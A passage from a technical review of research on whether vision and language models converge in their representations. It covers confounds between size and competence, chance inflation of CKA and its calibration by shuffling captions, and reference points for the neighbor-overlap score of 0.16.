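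The estimates are also unstable when size and competence are strongly correlated, a condition known as collinearity. Only exceptions, such as small but competent models and large but weak ones, help separate their effects, and most samples contain few of them. In a regression with both predictors, a correlation of 0.85 between them multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by 1/(1 − 0.85²), or about 3.6.

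With 12 models, as in the main plot, the 95% interval would run from about −0.08 to 0.86 for the partial correlation of 0.54, and from about −0.56 to 0.64 for the partial correlation of 0.06. A small change in the data can reverse the conclusion. If the correlation with alignment were 0.80 for size and 0.75 for competence, the partial correlations would be about 0.47 for size and 0.22 for competence.

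Measurement error adds to the problem. If the Wikitext score measures competence imperfectly, holding it fixed doesn't hold competence fixed, and some of the effect of competence will be attributed to size.

### Following models through training

A better way to separate size from competence is to vary one and keep the other constant. The simplest method uses checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. All checkpoints of a model have the same number of parameters, architecture and vector length. If alignment rises from one checkpoint to the next, the cause cannot be growth in size or the chance effects of a wider or deeper network.

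Pythia, a family of language models made for research, comes with 154 checkpoints at each size. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) used 153 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and 186 of another model, OLMo-7B. But part of that study compared each model's vectors with the same model's final vectors. This comparison must end in perfect agreement, so an increase in similarity is not evidence that different models become more alike.

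*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) describes a design that compares models with each other. It pairs Pythia models that differ only in their random seed, at 29 points during training and at each of five sizes, so the amount of training and the size vary independently. The study mainly tests whether the individual entries of the two models' vectors correspond, and uses RSA as a check. Both models in a pair process the same text, so even rising agreement would be little evidence about whether text models and image models converge.

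*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) left for future research whether image-text alignment appears early in training and strengthens or emerges suddenly. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, tracked alignment through training in small networks. They trained an image encoder on 29,000 photographs and, separately, three text encoders of 33 million parameters each on the captions. One text encoder learned by predicting the next token. The other two were joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, which learn to give similar vectors to two views of the same thing. The views were parts of a single caption for one JEPA and different captions of the same image for the other.

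All three text encoders started at the chance level of 0.01 and became more aligned with the image encoder during training, so alignment can rise while size stays the same. The image encoder was learning at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show how much each encoder contributed. The final neighbor scores were 0.042 for next-token prediction, 0.047 for the JEPA trained on parts of one caption and 0.062 for the JEPA trained on different captions. The training objective therefore matters at equal size and with the same captions, although the JEPA trained on different captions also had information about which captions belonged together.

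### Models of equal size

The other approach is to train several models of the same size on different data. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, trained language models of 3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens each, varying only the share of text involving reasoning, such as code, mathematics and science, from 0 to 100% in steps of 25 points. They then measured alignment on the Wikipedia captions, using 20 neighbors and averaging over three vision models. Alignment generally rose with the share of reasoning text up to 75% and fell at 100%. Han and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on reasoning text may lack the vocabulary to describe what is in an image. Because all these models have the same number of parameters and training tokens, neither measure can explain the differences in alignment.

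The same study shows that text prediction can diverge from other abilities. The researchers again used 3-billion-parameter models, this time in a series of 11 data mixtures, and tested them on questions about images after connecting them to a vision model and training the combination. The best text predictor answered 32.4% of the questions correctly, while the worst answered 33.4%, the highest result in the series. The differences are small, and answering questions about images isn't the same as alignment, but the results give some reason not to use text prediction as a measure of every vision-related ability.

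Even the ranking of two models can depend on when in training someone measures them. Han and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. The model that was clearly better at predicting text by the end had weaker language performance than the other for about the first 600 billion tokens.

In *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025), researchers trained a vision encoder of fixed size in systems that combined it with language models of three sizes, then measured its alignment with five other language models. The encoder aligned more closely with these five when it had been trained with a larger language model. The larger language model thus improved the encoder's training without any change in the encoder's size. The result doesn't bear directly on the hypothesis, though, because the encoder had learned together with a language model.

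The most informative design would train models of several sizes, each on several amounts of data. Han and colleagues did this with five sizes, from 340 million to 13 billion parameters, and eight amounts of web text, from none to 100 billion tokens, but they report results for these models only on questions about images.

Balestriero and LeCun come closest for image-text alignment. They trained JEPAs on texts describing web images and scored them against DINOv2 on the 1,024 Wikipedia captions that Huh and colleagues had used. A model with 33 million parameters had a neighbor score of 0.108 when the texts came from 2.16 million images, 0.111 with 10 million, and 0.125 with both 50 and 100 million. Tripling the size to 109 million parameters made little difference at 2.16 million images (0.109) and lowered the score slightly at 50 million (0.116). In another comparison, on a smaller set of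 captions, they trained text encoders of 11, 33, 109 and 335 million parameters, whose alignment with DINOv2 was 0.228, 0.228, 0.233 and 0.227.

In these experiments, more data raised alignment but more parameters did not. This counts against the capacity argument but falls well short of refuting it. The encoders were far smaller than the language models in the main plot, the comparison across four sizes used only one training run per size, and a larger network may need more data before its size helps. The size comparisons also used JEPAs rather than models that predict the next token.

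A JEPA with 109 million parameters, trained on the texts of 940 million images, scored 0.184. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger, scored 0.154 on the same test. This is strong evidence against using size to measure capability across training methods, though the comparison somewhat favors the small model. An image captioner wrote most of its training texts, so they were unusually rich in visual detail, and another run with a different setting scored only 0.121. Training the same network on the same texts with next-token prediction gave 0.111, so the texts alone cannot explain the result. The small model could not be included in the original plot, because it doesn't predict text and so has no bits-per-byte score.

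## How larger models can score higher by chance

Larger models can also get higher alignment scores without any change in what they have learned, because they have longer vectors and more layers. Gröger and colleagues measured both effects. A plot of alignment against size or competence could therefore slope upward even if the models' representations were not converging.

### Longer vectors

Suppose that, for each of *n* inputs, two unrelated models each output a vector of *d* independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The numerator of CKA is, up to a constant, the sum of the squared covariances between every entry of one model's vectors and every entry of the other's. The true covariances are all zero, but estimates from *n* inputs are usually slightly off, and their squares average 1/(*n* − 1). Squares can't cancel out, so the *d*² of them add up to about *d*²/*n*. On the same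 scale, the denominator is about *d* when *n* is much larger than *d*, so the two models have a CKA of roughly *d*/*n*.

For longer vectors the denominator grows as well, and the chance level for this kind of noise becomes about

$$\frac{d^2/n}{d+d^2/n}=\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,024 inputs, the score expected by chance is about 0.11 for vectors of 128 entries, 0.50 for 1,024 entries and 0.89 for 8,192 entries, the longest in the main plot.

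In a space with very many dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another. Each model's table of inner products then has large values on the diagonal, where each input is paired with itself, and values near zero elsewhere, so any two such tables look alike. Gröger and colleagues prove that CKA also approaches 1 for models that really are related, however weak the relationship, if the number of dimensions grows while the number of inputs stays fixed.

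The entries of a trained model's vectors are not independent, so vector length alone doesn't fix the chance level. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, use an exact formula for the average CKA after randomly re-pairing the inputs:

$$\frac{\sqrt{p_A\,p_B}}{n-1}$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the effective dimensions of the two layers. A layer whose vectors vary equally in 100 directions has an effective dimension of 100, and one whose vectors vary almost entirely in a single direction has an effective dimension near 1, even if they have thousands of entries. In practice, though, the chance level tends to rise with the number of entries. When Gröger and colleagues compared vision models within two families on the same 1,024 images, the correction for chance correlated at 0.88 with the models' combined width.

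The neighbor score's chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1), regardless of vector length. If two models are unrelated, model B's *k* neighbors of an input are a random draw from the other *n* − 1 inputs, so each of model A's neighbors has a *k*/(*n* − 1) chance of being among them. RSA also largely avoids the problem, since its chance level stayed near zero at every width in simulations.

### More layers to search

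The layer search adds a second source of inflation, because the highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. Suppose that the chance scores have mean μ and spread σ, and that the probability of a given layer pair exceeding μ by *t* or more is at most $e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$. With *M* layer pairs, the probability that at least one of them does so is at most *M* times as large. That bound drops below 1 only once *t* passes $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln M}$, so the highest score is unlikely to lie far beyond this point. More exactly,

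$$E[\text{highest score}] \le \mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\ln M}$$

where *C* is a constant, for which 3 is large enough. The argument works even if the layers resemble one another, as neighboring layers do. But it only sets a limit on the inflation and doesn't say how large the inflation will be.

For independent, normally distributed scores, the expected maximum is about 3.0 standard deviations (σ) above the mean with 384 layer pairs (12 × 32) and about 3.6σ above it with 3,200 (40 × 80). The expected maximum therefore grows very slowly with depth, and the size of the increase depends on σ. For the neighbor score with ten neighbors among 1,024 inputs, σ is only about 0.001 if the inputs contribute independently. Searching 3,200 layer pairs would then raise the chance level from just under 0.010 to about 0.013, which is small compared with the 0.16 at the top of the main plot.

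CKA scores are especially prone to inflation by chance, because CKA's chance level is already high for wide layers and a deeper model offers more such layers to choose from.

### Shuffling the captions

Instead of working out a separate correction for each measure, Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level from the models themselves:

1. Run the layer search on the true image-caption pairs and record the highest score.
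2. Shuffle the captions, so that each image has a random caption. Use the same shuffle for every layer of the language model.
3. Run the whole layer search again on the shuffled pairs and record the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times with new shuffles.
5. Put the true score and the shuffled scores in order and take the 95% quantile as the threshold *τ*.
6. Rescale the true score *T* to (*T* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), or set it to 0 if *T* is below *τ*.

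Shuffling breaks only the link between each image and its caption, leaving each model's vectors, layers and effective dimensions the same. The calibrated score for two unrelated models is above zero at most 5% of the time, and perfect agreement still gives a score of 1.

In a hypothetical example with 19 shuffles, there are 20 scores including the true pairing's, and the threshold is the 19th from the bottom. If the true pairing scores highest, the threshold is the highest shuffled score.

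| | Smaller language model | Larger language model |
|---|---|---|
| CKA, true pairs | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| CKA, threshold | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| CKA, calibrated | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Neighbor score, true pairs | 0.120 | 0.160 |
| Neighbor score, threshold | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| Neighbor score, calibrated | 0.108 | 0.148 |

The larger model has a higher CKA score than the smaller model before calibration but a lower one afterwards, because its threshold rose more than its raw score. The neighbor score hardly changes.

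Step 3 is essential. Gröger and colleagues simulated models whose layers were pure noise and increased the number of layers in each model from 2 to 128. The highest CKA rose with depth, even when they calibrated each layer pair separately before taking the maximum. The effect disappeared only when they repeated the whole search on the shuffled data. The procedure takes little compute for most measures, since a shuffle only relabels the inputs and the neighbor lists can be reused.

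### The re-test on 204 pairs

Gröger and colleagues applied the method to the 204 model pairs of the main plot, with 500 shuffles for most measures. They measured each trend by correlating the alignment scores with the language models' rank in competence.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
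| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbor score, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbor score, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Hybrid of CKA and neighbor score, *k* = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after rotating one model's vectors onto the other's as closely as possible. Calibrating it takes a lot of computation, so its figures come from only 48 model pairs, all involving DINOv2. The formula for unbiased CKA already gives an average of zero for unrelated models.

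The measures that use all pairs of inputs lost much of their trend, while those that use near neighbors kept theirs, as expected from the two chance levels. The main result of Huh and colleagues is therefore not a product of width or depth, since it is based on the neighbor score.

The evidence against a global trend is less firm. The correlation of 0.45 is positive, and the 204 pairs contain only 12 language models. For 12 independent observations, the 95% interval around 0.45 would run from about −0.17 to 0.81, which includes both no trend and a strong one. The rise of global similarity with competence weakened, but all 204 pairs were more similar than chance at the 5% level under both CKA and the neighbor score.

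Based on these results, Gröger and colleagues propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It holds that networks trained on different data, with different objectives and in different modalities, converge to shared local neighborhood relationships, meaning that they increasingly agree on which items are close to one another. The name refers to Plato's student Aristotle, who discussed relations in his *Categories*. The hypothesis is a weaker version of the Platonic one, because two models with the same overall geometry must have the same neighborhoods, but two models with the same neighborhoods can differ in overall geometry.

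The hypothesis covers which items are neighbors, not how far apart they are. To test local distances, Gröger and colleagues used CKA with a kernel so narrow that only very close items count as similar. Raw scores were near 1, but for most pairs they were no higher than with shuffled captions. This is weak evidence of disagreement, because such a narrow kernel makes nearly every item similar only to itself, so the two tables contain little information about distances.

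### A real benefit of width

Results for random noise may not apply to trained networks. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) gives another reason wider models could have higher CKA. It treats a representation as a sum of directions, one for each attribute of the input, such as being an animal or being red. When directions overlap, unrelated attributes interfere with one another and distort the similarity between inputs. A space with more dimensions has room for more directions that barely overlap, so the similarity of two inputs depends more on the attributes they share, which are the same for every model.

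To check this, Bangachev and colleagues extracted directions from 30 models with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each vector from a small number of directions. These directions overlapped less in wider models, but the models' original vectors were no closer to perpendicular. They say this second result refutes the explanation by chance.

That conclusion goes too far, because the shuffling experiments measured the chance level of real vision models directly, and it rose with width. Both effects can exist together, and calibration helps to tell them apart. Shuffling the captions removes alignment that comes from shared attributes, so the threshold would not include it. If this benefit were large, calibrated CKA should still rise clearly with width, but it did not in the re-test.

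The same model may explain why neighborhoods agree better than overall geometry. Two inputs that share many attributes end up close together in any good model. But models can weight the attributes differently, which changes the distances between inputs without necessarily changing which are closest.

### When calibration reverses a trend

The strongest challenge to the re-test comes from Shi and colleagues, who point out that the threshold in the layer search depends on the layers with the highest chance level, while the true score may come from other layers.

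In the invented example, suppose the smaller model's CKA score of 0.60 comes from a layer pair whose own threshold is only 0.20, and the larger model's 0.70 from a pair whose threshold is 0.22. Calibrated against those thresholds, the scores are 0.50 and 0.62, so alignment rises. But if another layer in the larger model has a very high effective dimension, it can raise the threshold for the whole search from 0.50 to 0.65. The calibrated maximum then falls from 0.20 to 0.14, even though the best-matching layers match better in the larger model.

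A threshold for the whole search is still right for testing whether two models are related at all, because any layer could have produced the highest score by luck. It is less suitable for comparing how strongly different models align.

Shi and colleagues tested their account on the same Wikipedia captions with 17 vision models and four families of language models. For each family, they calculated the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size, averaged over the vision models. For every family except BLOOMZ, they predicted the thresholds from each model's own vectors before computing any similarity between the new language models and the vision models.

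| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Trend in highest CKA | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In all four families, the threshold followed the highest chance level among the layers. Where that level grew at least as fast as the raw score, calibration removed or reversed the trend. In Pythia, the raw score grew by 0.024 with each doubling of size and the threshold by only 0.006, so the trend survived. Shi and colleagues had predicted that Pythia's trend would drop by at least 0.10, but it dropped by 0.034. The Pythia result is among the better pieces of evidence for global convergence because the models span seven sizes and learned from the same data. The comparison includes only three sizes each of LLaMA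 and OpenLLaMA. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so a trend within either family can't have a p-value below 1/6.

When Shi and colleagues instead compared layers chosen beforehand, either halfway through each model or at the end, calibrated CKA rose with model size in all four families. For LLaMA, the correlations with size were 0.97 and 1.00, compared with −0.85 for the calibrated maximum. Cutting all vectors down to 128 components, to remove differences in width, hardly changed the trend. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

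Some of their other results complicate this defense. They expected that calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum would preserve the direction of LLaMA's trend, but the trend fell to −0.88, so the order of the two steps cannot be the whole explanation. Whether global similarity rises with size in the LLaMA family seems to depend on which layers one compares, and there is no agreed rule for choosing them.

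Huh and colleagues capped extreme values before scaling each vector to length 1. Removing the cap changed the BLOOMZ trend halfway through the models from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for the neighbor score. There is a good reason for the cap, but the reversal means that even the neighbor score's trend, which calibration leaves intact, can depend on a routine choice in preparing the data.

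The two groups also disagree about unbiased CKA. Gröger and colleagues report that calibration reduced its correlation with competence from 0.65 to −0.01, while Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.37 before calibration and 0.36 after it. The smaller change is more plausible in theory. For 1,024 inputs, the unbiased CKA of randomly re-paired data has a standard deviation of about 0.0014, so calibration should subtract only a few thousandths, which could remove a strong trend only if the scores themselves were tiny.

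### Which items are linked, and how far apart they are

Unlike CKA, the neighbor score is local and ignores distances. The re-test therefore cannot show whether the trend weakens because CKA is global or because it depends on distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these two explanations.

The study used the minimum spanning tree as the basis for a global measure that ignores distances. This tree is the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. A tree for *n* items has *n* − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. In the five-picture toy example, the vision model's tree links dog to cat, cat to horse, horse to car and car to bus. The language model's tree links dog to horse, horse to cat, cat to bus and bus to car. The trees share two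 of their four links, cat to horse and car to bus, so the score is 0.5.

To bring distances back in, they gave each shared link a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how closely the two models agree on its length:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde d_A - \log \tilde d_B|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\tilde d_A$ and $\tilde d_B$ are the link's lengths in the two models, each divided by a typical large distance in that model, and *τ* is now the tolerance, not the calibration threshold. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link's weight is about 0.91 at a tolerance of 1, about 0.39 at 0.1 and almost zero at 0.01.

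You and colleagues scored the same 204 pairs, with the layer search and calibration of the re-test, and calculated the average rank correlation between model size and alignment within families:

| Size of | Links compared | Links only | Tolerance 1 | Tolerance 0.1 | Tolerance 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Ten nearest neighbors | 0.913 | 0.735 | 0.376 | 0.293 |
| Language model | Spanning tree | 0.770 | 0.645 | 0.388 | 0.128 |
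| Vision model | Ten nearest neighbors | 0.755 | 0.775 | 0.707 | 0.363 |
| Vision model | Spanning tree | 0.889 | 0.850 | 0.722 | −0.174 |

Agreement on which items are linked rose with model size for both kinds of link. Its correlation with size weakened as the distances had to match more closely, and the decline from a tolerance of 1 to 0.0001 was statistically significant in all four rows. The scores necessarily shrank too, because a stricter tolerance can only lower the weights. A change in correlation is more informative because shrinking all scores by the same factor would leave it unchanged.

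Agreement on distances did rise in larger vision models, almost as reliably as agreement on links, down to a tolerance of 0.1. At 0.0001, two lengths must match to within about a hundredth of a percent for the link to keep much of its weight, so lengths that happen to nearly match may decide the score. For language models, however, the correlations had already fallen by about half or more at a tolerance of 0.1, where lengths that differ modestly still count.

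Shi and colleagues dispute that the spanning tree adds much global information. If no two distances are equal, the tree must contain the link from each item to its nearest neighbor. If it left one out, adding that link would create a loop, and removing the item's other link in the loop, which is longer, would give a shorter tree. Each link can connect at most two items to their nearest neighbors, so these links make up at least half of the tree.

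In their measurements on 136 vision-language pairs with 2,047 inputs, these links made up about 85% of each tree and about 88% of the links that two trees shared. That explains why tree overlap and the neighbor score are almost interchangeable in You and colleagues' results (rank correlation 0.968). You and colleagues say that "global" means connecting the whole set, and that individual links need not be long.

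The links that join separate groups of nearest neighbors are the part that could show something new. They overlapped more than chance in 93% of the pairs halfway through the models and in all of them at the last layer, so it is fairly well established that models share these links. It is unsettled whether the overlap grows with model size, as convergence would require. Among the BLOOMZ models, the trend at the last layer was 0.57, with a p-value of 0.23.

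Gröger and colleagues suggest that distances differ between models because training methods stretch or compress them differently while keeping their order. If this fully explained the mismatch, a single rising curve would convert one model's distances into the other's. Shi and colleagues fitted such curves and found that, for a typical pair of models, they explained only about 0.1% or less of the mismatch beyond what a straight line explained. Vision and language models therefore appear to differ in which pairs of items they place farther apart, not just in the scale of the distances.

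### What shuffling cannot remove

A calibrated score above zero means that two models treat an image and its caption as related, but it doesn't show why. If the models align because they have overlapping training data, similar architectures or similar training methods, shuffling the captions destroys that alignment too, so the threshold stays low and the calibrated score stays high. Calibration therefore doesn't change the contrast between BLOOMZ and LLaMA in the main plot or make the 12 related language models independent.

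The test also assumes that any image could equally well have any caption if the models were unrelated. This assumption fails when the inputs fall into groups. For example, if the inputs are 512 pictures of birds and 512 of buildings with their captions, two models that can tell birds from buildings but otherwise choose neighbors at random have an expected score of 10/511, or about 0.020. That is twice the 0.010 expected after shuffling all the captions. Calibration would correctly detect alignment, but the models would agree only on the distinction between birds and buildings, not on the neighbors within either group. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling only within groups in such cases, which requires knowing what the groups are.

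## What a score of 0.16 means

The highest alignment score in the main plot, 0.16, means that an image and its caption share, on average, 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbors. Huh and colleagues asked whether this is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with much left to explain. Researchers have since looked for better reference points than 0 and 1, such as the score between two vision models or the score of a model trained to match images with captions.

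### Far above chance, far from 1

The chance level is about 0.0098, so 0.16 is about 16 times chance. For every ten inputs, two unrelated models would share about one neighbor in total, while the best pair in the main plot shares 16 out of a possible 100. Correcting for chance hardly changes the score, however:

$$\frac{0.16-0.0098}{1-0.0098}\approx 0.152$$

The full calibration against shuffled captions would lower it only slightly more.

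A score of 0.16 is sixteen times chance, a ratio that is large mainly because the chance level is so low. Among a million inputs, chance would be 0.00001, so a score of 0.001 would be 100 times chance even though the models would agree on only one neighbor in a thousand. Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that the ratio is the wrong measure, since identical representations would agree completely however many inputs there were.

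Statistical significance doesn't measure the size of the agreement either. For a single pair of layers, chance scores vary by only about 0.001 around their average, so even a score of 0.02 would be overwhelming evidence that two models are related, though they would still disagree on about 98% of the neighbors. The slope of the main plot is evidence that models are becoming more alike, but not that they are already very similar. If scores rose in a perfectly straight line from 0.02 for the weakest models to 0.04 for the strongest, alignment would have doubled, but the strongest models would still disagree on about 96% of the neighbors.

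A score of 0.16 requires little agreement. If the earlier example of birds and buildings had 16 categories of 64 inputs instead of two of 512, models that agreed only on the categories would have an expected score of 10/63, or about 0.159, enough to match the highest score in the plot. Real models may agree in some other way. The average score would also be about 0.16 if one input in six had the same ten neighbors in both models and the others had none in common.

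### Why good models fall short of 1

Some disagreement comes from near-ties. If an image's tenth neighbor has a similarity of 0.401 and its eleventh 0.400, a trivial difference between two models can swap them, which may lower that image's score by a tenth.

A single extreme vector can push the score close to zero if researchers rank neighbors by raw inner products, according to *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026). The outlier enters the neighbor lists of a great many inputs and pushes out their true neighbors. With ordinary distances, the score stays near 1. An outlier is unlikely to explain the 0.16, because Huh and colleagues scaled all vectors to length 1, which makes the two rankings identical.

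Networks also pick up noise from their training data. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, studied pairs of identical networks that learn the same rule from separate, noisy sets of examples. For a very simple network, with one hidden layer and only linear operations, they derived the correlation between the two learned representations:

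$$\rho=\frac{\text{SNR}}{\text{SNR}+\frac{1}{\alpha-1}}\qquad(\alpha>1)$$

SNR is the strength of the signal relative to the noise, and α is the number of training examples per input dimension. If signal and noise are equally strong, the correlation is 0.5 with two examples per dimension and about 0.91 with eleven. The two networks fall short of perfect agreement even though they have the same design and task. Agreement also rose with SNR in more realistic networks trained on real data. The formula gives a reason for imperfect agreement, but nobody can convert it into an expected neighbor score for LLaMA and DINOv2.

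Image-text comparisons are also harder because a photograph and its caption carry different information. Huh and colleagues suggest that alignment is limited by each model's capacity and by the mutual information of the inputs, which is how much an image and its caption reveal about each other. They were unsure whether this limit matters in practice. CLIP's training rewards it for keeping only what images and captions share, yet it does well on many purely visual tasks.

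### What other pairs of models score

Herbst and colleagues provide several reference points on the same 1,024 Wikipedia pairs. They took models trained to place images and texts in a shared space and compared each model's image vectors with its own text vectors. They also compared models of the same modality with each other.

| Comparison | Neighbor score |
|---|---|
| Unrelated models (chance) | 0.010 |
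| SigLIP 2, images and captions | 0.079 |
| DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B | 0.143 |
| Highest score in the main plot | 0.16 |
| CLIP, images and captions | 0.199 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, images and captions | 0.224 |
| Two language models | about 0.5 |
| Two vision models | up to 0.538 |

A score of 0.16 is about a third of what good models achieve in the same-modality comparisons, and about 80% of CLIP's score. On two collections with cleaner captions, COCO and DOCCI, separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3 and beat CLIP, which scored 0.317 on COCO and 0.293 on DOCCI. The language models in these pairs were embedding models, which developers train to produce useful vectors for whole texts.

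Much more agreement is possible than CLIP achieves, though, since Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B reached 0.445 on DOCCI. CLIP is trained to place an image closer to its own caption than to other captions, not directly to give images the same neighbors as their captions. A model can be good at matching images to texts and still score low, as SigLIP 2 did at 0.079.

The same-modality scores also need caution. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) reports neighbor overlaps of 0.72 to 0.89 between two untrained copies of a vision network that differ only in their random weights, and an average of about 0.54 between untrained networks from different families. Untrained networks can therefore overlap about as much as the trained vision models in the table, presumably because they process the same pixels. Training does change this initial arrangement, since the overlap between trained and untrained networks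 was close to zero. But two vision models always receive identical input, unlike a vision model and a language model, so a same-modality score is a demanding benchmark for an image-text score.

The ceiling also changes with the test images. Koepke and colleagues compared vision models on ImageNet, whose images are labeled by category. The neighbor scores were 0.48 to 0.68 with one image per category and 0.73 to 0.82 with twenty. With twenty, all ten of an image's nearest neighbors can come from its own category, so two models' neighbor lists are more likely to overlap.

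### Ceilings for the whole arrangement

For their main comparison, Koepke and colleagues used RSA and CKA, which take in all pairs of inputs. They had Google's Gemini write captions of different lengths for the ImageNet images, compared DINOv2-base with 12 language models, and calibrated the scores against shuffled captions. Image-text agreement was lower than the agreement between vision models, which serves as the ceiling:

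| Measure | Image-text agreement as a share of the vision ceiling |
|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92% |
| RSA, all images | 51–58% |
| RSA, images within one category | 77–85% |
| RSA, category averages | about 84% (0.79 against 0.94) |

Vision and language models appear to agree almost as well as two vision models do when measured by CKA alone, but RSA on the same images suggests a large gap. How high a score looks also depends on the ceiling it is compared with. DINOv2-base and OpenLLaMA-3B had an RSA of 0.55 with 500-word captions. That is 58% of the 0.95 that vision models of the same family reach, but 67% of the 0.82 between DINOv2 and DINOv3. The lower ceiling seems fairer for a claim about models that differ in design and training.

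Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two modalities share a coarse layout but differ in fine structure, with the largest gap at the finest level. The shares in the table fit this only partly. Agreement within categories, which is the finest level, comes about as close to its ceiling as agreement on category averages. The largest shortfall is in RSA over all images, where most pairs come from different categories. Relative to the ceiling, the models' representations therefore differ most in how far apart they place a particular dog and a particular teapot. Huh and colleagues considered a similar comparison, between an orange and Bill Gates, unimportant.

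### Better captions raise the score, up to a point

If missing information holds the score down, fuller captions should raise it. Huh and colleagues tested this using the long image descriptions in the Densely Captioned Images dataset. They had a language model summarize each description at several lengths, then scored the same images with each version. Longer captions gave higher scores on average. Herbst and colleagues did the same with DOCCI. In one example, cutting the description of a toy bear to 10% of its length removed details such as the color of its paws and the shadows on the wall. Shorter captions lowered the scores but left the ranking of the model pairs largely unchanged.

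The largest increase comes from work on video. Zhu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Reflections*, give what they call a partial answer to the question about 0.16, namely that the test data were too poor. They used 1,024 short videos, each with captions by ten different people. With one frame and one caption, the best image-text score was about 0.21. With more frames and all ten captions, scores came close to 0.4 without any change to the models. Going from one caption to ten raised scores by 60% on average. They fitted the curve

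$$\text{score}=S_\infty-\left(C_f\,n_f^{-\alpha}+C_c\,n_c^{-\beta}\right)$$

where $n_f$ is the number of frames and $n_c$ the number of captions. The terms in brackets are the losses from having too few of each, and $S_\infty$ is the score that would remain with unlimited data. For DINOv2, the fitted curve starts at 0.19 with one frame and one caption and levels off at 0.37. For VideoMAEv2, a model trained on video, it levels off at 0.41.

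The curves fit very well, but the limits are extrapolated from at most ten captions per video. If the limits are roughly right, poor test data account for about half of what DINOv2 could score. Poor test data don't explain the gap between 0.4 and 1, or even the whole gap between 0.4 and the 0.5 that same-modality pairs reach on Wikipedia data.

More captions can also raise scores without adding information. Zhu and colleagues used a language model to split single long video captions into ten short ones, which together scored higher than the original. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* averaged a language model's vectors over several captions of the same image and measured agreement by how well a linear formula predicts one model's vectors from the other's. When the formula predicted caption vectors from image vectors, agreement rose with the number of captions averaged, up to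 about ten, although people had written only five and the rest were paraphrases of those five. Averaging several generated images per caption also helped, up to about seven images. Neither kind of averaging helped when images were paired with the wrong captions. Paraphrases add little information about a picture, so some of the original shortfall was probably the kind of noise Huh and colleagues asked about, caused by accidents of wording that averaging cancels out.

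Koepke and colleagues found that longer captions increase image-text agreement only up to a point. Gemini's captions ranged from a single sentence to more than 1,000 words. On ImageNet, agreement stopped rising at 100 to 250 words, while it was still well below the same-modality ceiling. On the 1,024 Wikipedia images, RSA rose from 0.48 to 0.64 and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82 with longer captions, and both leveled off by about 250 words.

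The original Wikipedia captions gave lower agreement than even Gemini's shortest captions. Agreement between language models was also lower on them. Two language models from different families had an RSA of 0.75 on the Wikipedia captions, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 for pairs of language models on Gemini's. The score of 0.16 comes from these terse, noisy captions, so it understates how similar the models' representations can be on better data.

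The plateau has more than one possible explanation. Koepke and colleagues take it as evidence that missing information is no longer the obstacle. But the study represents each caption by the average of its token vectors, and averaging over 1,000 words may blur the details that the extra words provide. High agreement among language models doesn't rule this out, because the same averaging would blur the details in all of them. The prompt for the longest version also required Gemini to keep adding detail until it reached at least 1,000 words, which may have produced padding.

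### The three largest directions of variation

Koepke and colleagues split each model's representation into directions to find out where the agreement lies. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a model's vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. For 5,000 ImageNet images with 500-word captions, they kept only the first few directions in DINOv2-base and OpenLLaMA-3B and recalculated all the distances.

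RSA between the two models peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 as the researchers added the rest. Across all 12 language models, agreement peaked at three directions in 23 of 24 comparisons, counting individual images and category averages separately. It then fell by 0.10 to 0.25 for individual images but by only 0.05 to 0.08 for category averages.

The same analysis explains why CKA gives such a favorable picture. CKA can be written as a sum over pairs of directions, one from each model:

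$$\text{CKA}=\sum_{i,j} w^A_i\,w^B_j\,\left(u^A_i\cdot u^B_j\right)^2$$

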